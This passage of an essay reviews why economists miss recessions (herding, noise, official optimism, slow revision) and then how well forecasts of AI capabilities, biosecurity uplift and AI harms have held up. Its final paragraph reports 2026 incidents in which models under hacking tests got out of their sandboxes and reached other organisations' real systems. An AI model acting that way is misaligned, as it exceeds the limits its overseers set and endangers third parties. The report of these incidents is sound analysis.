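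*Why can't professional macroeconomic forecasters predict recessions?* (2019), a conference paper, links herding directly to recessions using a survey of individual forecasters by the Spanish research foundation Funcas. The forecasters were too optimistic before recessions. In the paper's account, some raised their forecasts too much after better-than-expected data, which pushed up the consensus, and others followed it. Inattention in good times was not the cause, and herding could produce this optimism without anyone hiding a recession forecast. The evidence comes from one country, though, and forecasters responding to overlapping news could appear to follow one another.

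*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a more recent working paper by Allayioti and Garratt from the European Central Bank, studied forecasts for nine currencies against the dollar up to the end of 2024, with about 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. One test checks whether forecasters who are far from the consensus later revise towards it. It suggested herding in 86 percent of cases when they used the same month's consensus, which forecasters may not have seen yet, and in 44 percent when they used the previous consensus. Their other tests pointed more often to anti-herding or to neither. Measures of uncertainty also explained little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters stay close to the consensus when the outlook is unclear. These results may not apply to growth forecasts, since currency forecasters may have different clients.

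### Noise that looks like strategy

Clements argues that herding and anti-herding may be illusions. He uses "noise" to mean anything in a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate, such as a quirk in an economist's model or a wrong view of long-run growth.

Suppose the consensus forecast is 2 percent. An economist who never looks at other forecasts would also say 2 percent, but a quirk in her model produces 2.3 this quarter. By next quarter the quirk has gone and she publishes 2.0. A test based on revisions counts this as herding because her forecast moved towards the consensus. The test from Bernhardt and colleagues counts the 2.3 as anti-herding because it was above the consensus and more likely than not to be too high.

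Clements derived these results mathematically and then ran the tests on the Philadelphia Fed's survey, with about 150 forecasters at each horizon. For the shortest-range forecasts of US growth, the revision test classed about a third of forecasters as herding, while a version of the Bernhardt test classed about a third of growth forecasters as anti-herding. The same people can hardly be doing both, but noise would produce this contradiction. A third test, which he showed mathematically to be robust to noise, rarely found either behavior. He concluded that the forecasters were probably not herding.

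His list of 20 earlier studies also supports this. Of the seven published between 1989 and 2003, six reported herding of some kind. All seven published between 2010 and 2013 reported anti-herding. Forecasters are unlikely to have changed their behaviour so completely in a few years. The Bernhardt test, which became popular between the two periods, is a more likely cause. Clements had already used the test himself in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (2015), which reported that US forecasters exaggerated their differences except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd.

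In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) use the same survey and disagree with him. They find that forecasters give too little weight to information everyone has, including the previous quarter's consensus, and too much to their own private information. They argue that forecasters do this on purpose, to stand out. The Philadelphia survey's anonymity should remove that motive, but Gemmi and Valchev report that panellists submit the same numbers to surveys that print their names. If so, economists can't rely on anonymity alone to learn what forecasters privately believe.

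The dispute matters less for recessions than it may seem, because neither explanation suggests that a panel of US forecasters is holding back many recession calls. If forecasters exaggerate, they publish forecasts further from the consensus than their real beliefs, so a forecaster who privately feared a recession would be more likely to announce it. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that real beliefs are between 20 and 80 percent less spread out than published forecasts, and that exaggeration makes the consensus more accurate because the exaggerated private errors cancel out. Those estimates depend on their model as well as on the data. Noise would make the consensus neither more pessimistic nor more optimistic.

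### How a consensus can be wrong without herding

How much accuracy a consensus gains from averaging depends on how similar its members' errors are. If every forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of *N* forecasts has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

If 28 forecasters made independent errors, their consensus would have a typical error about 81 percent smaller than a single forecaster's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the consensus error would be only 5 percent smaller, and adding a thousand more forecasters would barely help. In the Blue Chip data the reduction was 22 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 if we treat the firms as equally accurate.

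Such a correlation can arise without anyone copying. Forecasters wait for the same official figures, many estimate similar models from the same few past recessions, and some start from the same government forecast. A shock such as the pandemic throws off every forecast at once, even if the economists worked independently.

People can also copy each other without trying to protect their careers. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare reputational herding with "statistical herding", in which each person sees what earlier people chose and, after a few similar choices, sensibly gives those choices more weight than a single private clue. Everyone who follows then makes the same choice, so their private clues never become public. A forecaster who moves towards the consensus in this way may improve her own accuracy while making the consensus less informative.

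Paying forecasters to dissent would help if they were hiding warnings. If they all rely on the same information, the payments would only produce the kind of spread that Laster and colleagues describe, in which some economists forecast recessions they don't particularly expect. To reduce shared errors, a survey would need to include forecasters who use different data or methods and collect their forecasts before they see one another's.

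### What constrains official forecasters

Official forecasters have other reasons for caution. A finance ministry that forecast a recession would be criticising its own policies. A public warning might also frighten companies into cutting investment and help cause the recession. Staff at an international body may worry about offending member governments, as some at the IMF did before 2008. These pressures are plausible, but few studies have measured how much any of them changes published forecasts.

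The Blue Chip data include forecasts from the White House and the Congressional Budget Office. Laster and colleagues found no significant tendency for government agencies' forecasts to be above or below the consensus. But the group was small, and the figures are from December, when forecasters already know a lot about the coming year. Private and official forecasters could also have been equally optimistic, which a comparison with the consensus would not reveal.

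Forecasts that officials keep secret make a better comparison. Federal Reserve economists forecast many of the same variables as the Philadelphia panel to inform the Fed's own decisions, and the Fed releases their forecasts only after five years. Gemmi and Valchev found that the staff forecasts did not overreact or underreact to news, and they take this as a sign that publicity causes the bias in the private forecasts. They may be right, but a staff forecast combines the work of many economists, so individual quirks would cancel out even if publicity had no effect. The comparison also concerns how forecasters use news in general, so it doesn't show that Fed staff were better at calling recessions.

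The clearest evidence on published forecasts is that the IMF's record closely matches that of private forecasters. If IMF economists were suppressing recession calls to please governments, private forecasters would have to be suppressing about as many for their own reasons, or taking their numbers from the IMF. Unless one of those is true, political pressure can explain little of the IMF's failure to forecast recessions a year ahead.

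## Are forecasters too optimistic, or too slow to change their minds?

Forecasters with no reputation to protect could still miss a recession. They may sincerely expect things to go well, or they may be slow to give up an earlier view, which economists call forecast smoothing. Both leave the growth forecast too high before a recession, so to tell them apart we also have to look at periods when the economy picks up. An optimist's forecast will then still be too high, or about right, while a smoother's will be too low because it lags behind the good news.

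### Rosy official forecasts

The clearest evidence of optimism comes from governments' own forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with actual outcomes.

| How far ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too high by | Growth forecast too high by, if made in a boom |
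|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4 points | 0.2% of output | 0.9 points |
| Two years | 1.1 points | 0.8% of output | 2.3 points |
| Three years | 1.8 points | 1.5% of output | 3.6 points |

The last column applies Frankel's estimates to a country whose output was 3 percent above its long-run trend when the government made the forecast. Those estimates may exaggerate the effect of booms, because a trend line that runs through a later crash makes the years just before it look like a boom. The crisis also strongly affects the averages, because many of the European records cover only 2001 to 2009. In a nine-year record, one forecast that is 6 points too high adds about 0.7 points to the average error.

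Overly optimistic growth forecasts make budget forecasts too optimistic as well. When growth fell one percentage point short of its forecast, the budget balance fell short of its own by about half a percent of output. The three-year forecasts of the United States and Britain overestimated the budget balance by about 3 percent of output, roughly the size of their actual deficits. Both governments kept wrongly predicting that their deficits would disappear.

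Frankel argues that budget rules add to this optimism, because politicians can meet a target by changing the forecast instead of the budget. Among 16 Western European countries, those bound by the euro area's deficit limits overestimated growth two years ahead by about a percentage point more than the others. Frankel also reports that the limits make forecasts more optimistic in booms. The evidence for this is weaker, because each point of output above trend added about as much to the two-year error in the euro countries (0.52 points) as it did across all 31 countries with two-year data (0.50 points).

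Chile's government forecasts of growth one year ahead were too low by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Frankel credits budget institutions, created in 2000, that keep politicians away from the forecasts. But Chile's budget data go back to 1977, so its record also covers many years before the reform.

The IMF's forecasts are less optimistic. Celasun and colleagues found little bias in its growth forecasts for the current and next year, but forecasts for the median country were about 0.3 percentage points too high two years ahead and 0.5 points too high three to five years ahead. For about half of all countries, average past growth predicted future growth at least as well as the IMF's longer-range forecast.

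Some of this apparent optimism may only reflect the fact that economies suffer sudden collapses more often than sudden leaps. A country that grows 3 percent in nine years out of ten and shrinks 3 percent in the tenth has median growth of 3 percent but average growth of 2.4 percent. An economist who forecasts 3 percent every year is right nine times in ten, but is still 0.6 percentage points too optimistic on average. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office similarly notes that a few large errors around crises and recoveries can heavily influence the average error. But this can't fully explain the optimism in the IMF's longer-range forecasts, because Celasun and colleagues had already left out 2009, wars and major natural disasters.

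Critics often accuse the IMF of optimism about countries that borrow from it. Luna (2014), in *IMF Forecasts in the Context of Program Countries*, found that between 2002 and 2011 this bias was significant only for countries with exceptional access, meaning IMF loans above the usual limits. An optimistic forecast makes a very large loan easier to justify. But these countries were also in the deepest trouble, which made them among the hardest to forecast.

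Private forecasters make some of the same errors without having the same motive. Carriere-Swallow and Marzluf (2021), in *Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts*, found similar patterns in forecasts for IMF borrowers, the IMF's regular forecasts, and forecasts from Consensus Economics. Forecasts for the next two years tended to be too optimistic after credit had grown quickly relative to output, which forecasters could see at the time. There is evidence that credit booms often come before financial crises, so this looks more like neglect of a known warning sign than general optimism.

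Optimism may even help to cause downturns. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and budget problems were more likely in countries whose earlier growth forecasts had been too high. To test whether the optimism was a cause, they used the IMF's nearly random assignment of staff to countries. If they are right, some forecasts that failed to predict a recession also contributed to it, because governments borrowed against growth that never came.

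### What psychology adds

Psychologists have long reported that people think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Economists sometimes use this "optimism bias" to explain rosy forecasts, but psychologists disagree about whether it exists.

Accurate answers about risk can look optimistic. Suppose that 95 people out of 100 have a 1 percent risk of some disease and the other five have an 80 percent risk. The average risk is about 5 percent, so the 95 are right to say that theirs is below average. If they each mark −1 on a scale from −3 (far below average) to 3 (far above), and the other five mark 3, the average answer is −0.8. The group seems too optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for such statistical effects and found no optimism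 left over. If anything, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

Replications don't settle whether people are too optimistic. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, records which findings other researchers have repeated. Its entry *Why it won't happen to me* lists a successful 2020 replication of a 1984 study, with a weaker effect of 0.4 standard deviations. But a replication that asks people to compare themselves with the average will also reproduce any statistical illusion in the original. FORRT's entry *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* covers a 2010 study that argued that having a stake in an outcome makes people think it more likely. A 2016 attempt to replicate the study failed.

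An economist forecasting Portugal's output isn't judging a personal risk, so research on wishful thinking is more relevant than research on optimism about personal risks, but the evidence for wishful thinking is weaker. The argument that official forecasts are optimistic therefore rests on the forecasts themselves and on the incentives of the governments that publish them.

### Nordhaus's test for smoothing

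Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a way to detect slow revision. Suppose an economist cuts her growth forecast for a year from 3 to 2 percent, and she knows from experience that she usually follows a one-point cut with another of 0.35 points. She should then expect her next forecast to be 1.65 percent. That is already her best estimate, so she should publish it now instead of 2 percent. An economist who uses everything she knows therefore can't predict her next revision from her last one. If her revisions tend to follow one another in the same direction, she is absorbing news too slowly.

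Nordhaus applied this to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already looked at about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. They thought the pattern was consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes because such changes might make them look inconsistent.

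An and colleagues ran the test on all 63 countries in their recession study. They estimated

(April-to-October revision) = *a* + *b* × (revision from the previous October to April),

with an adjustment for each country. If forecasters absorb news fully, *b* is zero.

| Estimate of *b* | Consensus | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Advanced economies | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Emerging economies | 0.38 | 0.27 |

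When private forecasters had cut a forecast by one point by April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by October. The margin of error around that estimate is small but probably understated, because the 1,306 country-years come from only 23 calendar years and world news often moves many countries' forecasts together.

We can use this estimate to work out roughly how much smoothing contributed to the missed recessions. In recession years the consensus fell by about 2.8 points between October and April, and was still 2.0 points too high. A user who knew about smoothing would have lowered the April forecast by another 0.35 × 2.8, or about 1 point, which would have removed half the remaining error. A forecast that had fallen from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would have been lowered to about zero. With this correction, some of the April forecasts that missed a recession could have predicted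 it.

The correction would have helped much less a year ahead, because forecasters had hardly begun to revise and there was little revision to extend. Between April and October of the year before a recession, the consensus fell by only about 1 point and ended up 4.8 points too high. If the same 0.35 applied then, the correction would have removed about 0.4 of those 4.8 points.

### Are forecasters quicker in recessions?

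An and colleagues then allowed *b* to differ between recession years and other years. For the consensus, *b* was 0.35 in other years and about 0.09 in recession years, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that forecasters show no such rigidity in recessions, and they cite similar results for the United States and for a large group of countries. Between April and October, forecasters also cut their forecasts by about 1.6 points more in recession years than in other years, regardless of how much they had already cut.

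Forecasters probably do revise somewhat more promptly in a crisis, but the difference between 0.35 and 0.09 is only weakly significant. A more serious problem is that the comparison sorts years by how they turned out, which nobody knew in April. Once the model allows for the extra 1.6-point cut in every recession year, *b* measures only whether the countries with the largest early cuts also had the largest later ones. It would be close to zero if forecasters had absorbed all the news by April and then received more bad news, or if they had been slow by about the same amount in every recession. We can't tell from these results which happened.

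### Booms

Comparing recessions with booms is a better way to separate the explanations, because they make different predictions about good years.

| If forecasters miss recessions mainly because of | Forecasts for recession years should be | Forecasts for boom years should be |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Too high | Too high, or about right |
| Fear of a lone false alarm | Too high | About right |
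| Smoothing | Too high | Too low |
| Too little information | Too high | Too low, until the data arrive |

Forecasts for the 175 boom years in An and colleagues' data stayed too low, and were still about 1.5 points too low in the final December. So optimism, or fear of announcing bad news, can't be the only reason forecasters miss big swings, though they may still be prone to either. A panel whose forecasts are 0.3 points too optimistic in a typical year can still forecast far too low in a boom.

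Smoothing, a lack of information, and economic models that tend to pull forecasts back towards normal growth all remain possible explanations. A lack of information explains the December error less well, because forecasters have most of the year's data by then. Smoothing fits better, but it should also leave forecasts too high late in a recession year, and by October of those years the average error was only 0.4 points. Forecasters seem to have caught up with bad news more fully than with good news. Later data revisions may account for part of the difference. Sorting years by final growth picks out some years that statisticians revised upwards after the forecasters had finished, although it should also pick out recessions that they revised downwards.

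This is compatible with Frankel's finding that governments are most optimistic in booms, because Frankel measured forecasts made during a boom about the years after it, while An and colleagues measured forecasts about the boom itself. Officials could easily underestimate growth in 2006 and then, once they had seen it, overestimate growth in 2009.

Celasun and colleagues found a similar sequence in the IMF's forecasts around the financial crisis, which were too high during the slump and too low during the recovery. They suggest forecasters may have compensated for a large mistake by becoming pessimistic, but slow revision would produce the same pattern.

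### A slow average of forecasters who overreact

An average forecast can be slow to change even if none of the individual forecasters are. This matters for Nordhaus's test because An and colleagues applied it to the consensus, not to individual economists.

Suppose everyone starts out expecting 2 percent growth, but growth will be zero. Three economists have private evidence pointing to −2, 0 and 2 percent respectively. The evidence is right on average, but each piece is only as reliable as the starting view. Each economist's best forecast is therefore halfway between 2 percent and the figure her own evidence points to. An overconfident economist moves 70 percent of the way to that figure.

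| Private evidence points to | Best forecast | Overconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | 0% | −0.8% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Average** | **1%** | **0.6%** |

When each economist makes the best forecast she can from her own evidence, the consensus moves only halfway to the truth. Each is right to be cautious about her evidence, but averaging the forecasts cancels the errors in that evidence without removing the caution. In the overconfident panel, each economist revises too much, and the consensus still doesn't fall far enough.

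Professional forecasters seem to behave like the overconfident panel. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied inflation forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's survey, which go back to 1968. They first repeated a test by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who had compared revisions to the average forecast with its later errors. When the average rose, inflation tended to come in higher still, so the average had moved too little. Broer and Kohlhas then compared each forecaster's revisions with that forecaster's own errors. When individuals raised their forecasts, inflation tended to come in lower than they now expected, so they had moved too far. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues independently found the same overreaction.

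The consensus forecast for US growth in 2009 could have fallen slowly because dozens of economists were reacting to different fragments of the news, so the slow fall is not good evidence that any of them was reluctant to accept it. But this explanation works only for news that reaches forecasters in different forms, and by early 2009 much of the bad news was in official statistics that they could all read.

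Researchers disagree about how forecasters use such public information. Bordalo and colleagues argue that people exaggerate whatever the latest news makes stand out, which implies that they overreact to everything. Broer and Kohlhas found overreaction to some public figures and underreaction to others. They attribute this to two kinds of overconfidence. Forecasters think their information is better than it is, and better than other people's. A forecaster who underrates her colleagues' information will trust last quarter's consensus too little, but she will also expect it to barely move, and so read too much into it when it does.

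Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreact to the previous consensus for inflation, but Gemmi and Valchev found underreaction to the previous consensus in the same survey. Gemmi and Valchev attribute the difference to their method, which measures only the part of each public figure that came as a surprise. Their result better matches the recession record, because the yield spread was also public and the same panel gave it too little weight for decades. But the spread is only one example, and forecasters may have had specific reasons to doubt it.

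The IMF's forecasts offer another way to look at individuals, because a small team of economists produces them for each country. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, examined forecasts for up to 188 countries since 1990 and found that the teams overreacted, mostly to good news. Leaving aside the largest revisions, when the teams raised a next-year forecast by a point, the outcome fell nearly half a point short of the new forecast. When they cut a forecast by a point, the new forecast was about right. Aktuğ and Rezghi suggest that economists pay closer attention in bad times, when mistakes do more harm.

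These results seem to conflict with the positive *b* of 0.21 that An and colleagues found for the IMF, but Aktuğ and Rezghi combined growth with other variables such as investment, trade and unemployment, and they removed the effect of each calendar year. That leaves out worldwide surprises such as 2009, when slow revision would matter most. For news about a single country, their evidence suggests that IMF economists raise their forecasts too far in good times but accept bad news readily enough once it arrives.

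## What have forecasts about AI capabilities and misuse got right and wrong so far?

Economists can check recession forecasts against several decades of outcomes. The comparable record for AI begins in about 2022, and most of it concerns how well AI systems would score on tests. Few forecasts with a known outcome cover how people would use the systems or how the systems would behave outside tests. So far, forecasters have underestimated test scores more often than they have overestimated them, and their record on everything else is mixed.

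### Test scores

The largest early set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters and experts on particular risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI, and AI models did much better than most participants had expected. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

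| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters and the experts probably both expected too little progress, but this is closer to one large mistake than to four, because all four results depended on how quickly large language models improved. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Because the results were linked, the chance could be higher, but no higher than that of the least likely result, which was 2.3 percent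 for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts.

The experts look much better than the superforecasters here only because these are questions where a lot happened. Experts also expected more progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 for the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

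Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

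Forecasters did better in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
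| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right partly by luck. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percent too low and the median after it about 10 percent too high, so the two groups' errors largely cancelled out.

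The biggest miss was on Cybench, the test closest to misuse. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some had called the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would bring scrutiny.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the result. Averaged over the five tests, 81 percent of the ranges contained it, which is very good calibration, although only 70 percent did for Cybench. But the respondents were not typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. If people that bullish were about right on average, a more sceptical panel would probably have forecast too little progress.

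Enthusiasm about AI didn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff, who finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, were particularly accurate in forecasting Cybench results. They did worst on questions about coding and machine-learning research, where they had expected more progress than occurred.

Another panel of experts underestimated progress on a coding test in late 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model from OpenAI scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. But the set had only 15 problems,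 as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. The new model solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. A forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, so a few lucky answers could account for part of the gap.

In 2026 a model came close to another of the panel's year-end forecasts within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April. It asked experts to forecast the longest software task that a model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. They forecast 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

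Forecasts about mathematics show how the wording of a question can affect the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI for Science* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a median chance of 10 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Some experts who gave low figures doubted that AI could do the mathematics. But many pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which made the early dates almost impossible to meet. Their forecasts were partly about when a prize could be awarded, and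 could still prove right on those terms.

One forecaster's results suggest that forecasts underestimate AI progress more on some kinds of task than on others. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews ten predictions made that January, each giving AI about an 80 or 20 percent chance of completing a particular task within the year. By August, AI was far ahead of the predictions in mathematics, roughly on track in video and logistics, and nowhere near organising a typical wedding for 100 guests. The forecaster judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but noted that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

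### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Biologists have underestimated what models can answer and overestimated what people can do with the answers.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about problems that come up in experiments with viruses. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, who estimated when a model would match a top team of virologists on the test. Their median answer was after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was off by five years or more, apparently partly because respondents didn't know how good the existing models were, much as economists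 can be months into a recession before they recognise it.

Forecasters made the opposite error about a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In 2025 it gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with minimal instruction. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Active Site randomly assigned about half the participants to use only the internet, while the rest could also use several AI models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 77 forecasters predicted the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks.

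| Median forecast, or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, or about 21 of its 77 members, but only four did. In the group without AI, five of 76 succeeded. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, and their forecasts were far too high even for the group without AI. They seem to have misjudged how hard the tasks are for a beginner as well as how much AI would help. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain. The order of the groups looks more reliable, because the superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and the virologists the highest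 in more than three-quarters of random resamplings of the data.

The trial gives weaker evidence about whether AI helps than the headline figures suggest. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the true success rate with AI could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The forecasters' figures imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, which is within that range, but they clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. Among people who stayed for the full eight weeks, 80 percent of those with AI managed to grow the cells, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it.

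AI helped novices far more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) estimates that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without. So a forecaster could reasonably have started by assuming that better answers would lead to better laboratory work, but good advice doesn't replace practical skill.

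One forecast in the AI Digest survey concerned both capabilities and misuse. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks the respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. Some had argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, but either ability was enough for a high rating.

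A 30 percent forecast of something that happened isn't necessarily a mistake. The same respondents gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for hacking and a 65 percent chance that it would raise its rating for models' ability to act independently, and it raised both. If the three decisions were independent, these forecasts would imply about a 12 percent chance of all three happening. The chance would be higher because one company made all three decisions about the same models, so the outcome isn't strong evidence that the forecasts were biased. OpenAI's rating is also its own judgement of a danger, and doesn't mean that anyone has used a model to make a weapon.

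### Money, opinion and disasters

The AI Digest respondents were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of their 80 percent confidence ranges contained the result. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have raised even the forecasts of faster growth to only about $19 billion. Revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year and then grew nearly fivefold.

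They overestimated public concern, however. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did. Some had thought job losses and safety worries would push the number much higher. This is a narrow measure, because someone can worry about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem.

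The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, publishes predictions and then grades them. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) scored the previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partly right and three misses. The editors had predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would cause the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks, but the editors found no attack that had triggered the discussion. They had also overestimated how much shopping AI agents would do. The predictions carry no probabilities, so we can't tell how surprised the editors should be.

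Forecasts about actual damage are rarer still. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked Metaculus users whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen. That outcome fits their forecast, but it would also fit a forecast of no risk at all.

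Another group of Metaculus users seems to have expected harm too soon. Between May and June 2023, 43 of them forecast when someone would first be reported to have used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to do significant harm in the real world (Metaculus, *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported*, 2023). Their median date was May 2024, with a three in four chance by mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved after May 2025, which may mean that no such harm had occurred or that nobody had decided what counts as significant.

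### Is capability underrated and harm overrated?

These results suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much harm it will cause. If this pattern held up, it would mean that we should raise experts' estimates of capability and lower their estimates of harm.

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities. Superforecasters, AI specialists, biologists and mathematicians all did so at some point between 2022 and 2026. However, nearly all the cases come from one technology during one period of rapid improvement, much as the recessions in An and colleagues' study cluster in 2009. The same forecasters could also miss a slowdown in the next few years. There are already exceptions, as the AI Digest respondents were right about two tests and overestimated progress on a third.

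The evidence that forecasters overestimate harm from AI is very thin, because none of their clear overestimates concerns harm. The laboratory trial measured whether beginners could complete three tasks under supervision, and the question on public concern measured opinion. Some forecasts about real damage gave a very low probability to something that didn't happen, so we learn almost nothing from them. The others depend on questions that Metaculus hasn't resolved yet. Revenue is also a real-world effect, and forecasters underestimated it by almost half.

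A simpler explanation that covers more of the cases is that forecasters seem to stay close to what they have already seen, so they guess too low when something speeds up, as economists do in a boom. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The laboratory trial needs a separate explanation because there were no earlier results to anchor on. The experts probably relied on their own experience in laboratories, where the novices they meet have teachers.

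Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, before and after they learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate, 30 had kept it the same and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, so learning that they had overestimated the novices made the forecasters a little less worried. It is hard to say whether that was the right amount, since one year's outcome can't show whether an estimate of 0.2 percent was accurate.

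### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed incidents closer to the sudden bad events studied in the rest of the forecasting literature. During hacking tests, models had reached real systems belonging to other organisations. Companies run such tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep the model off the internet.

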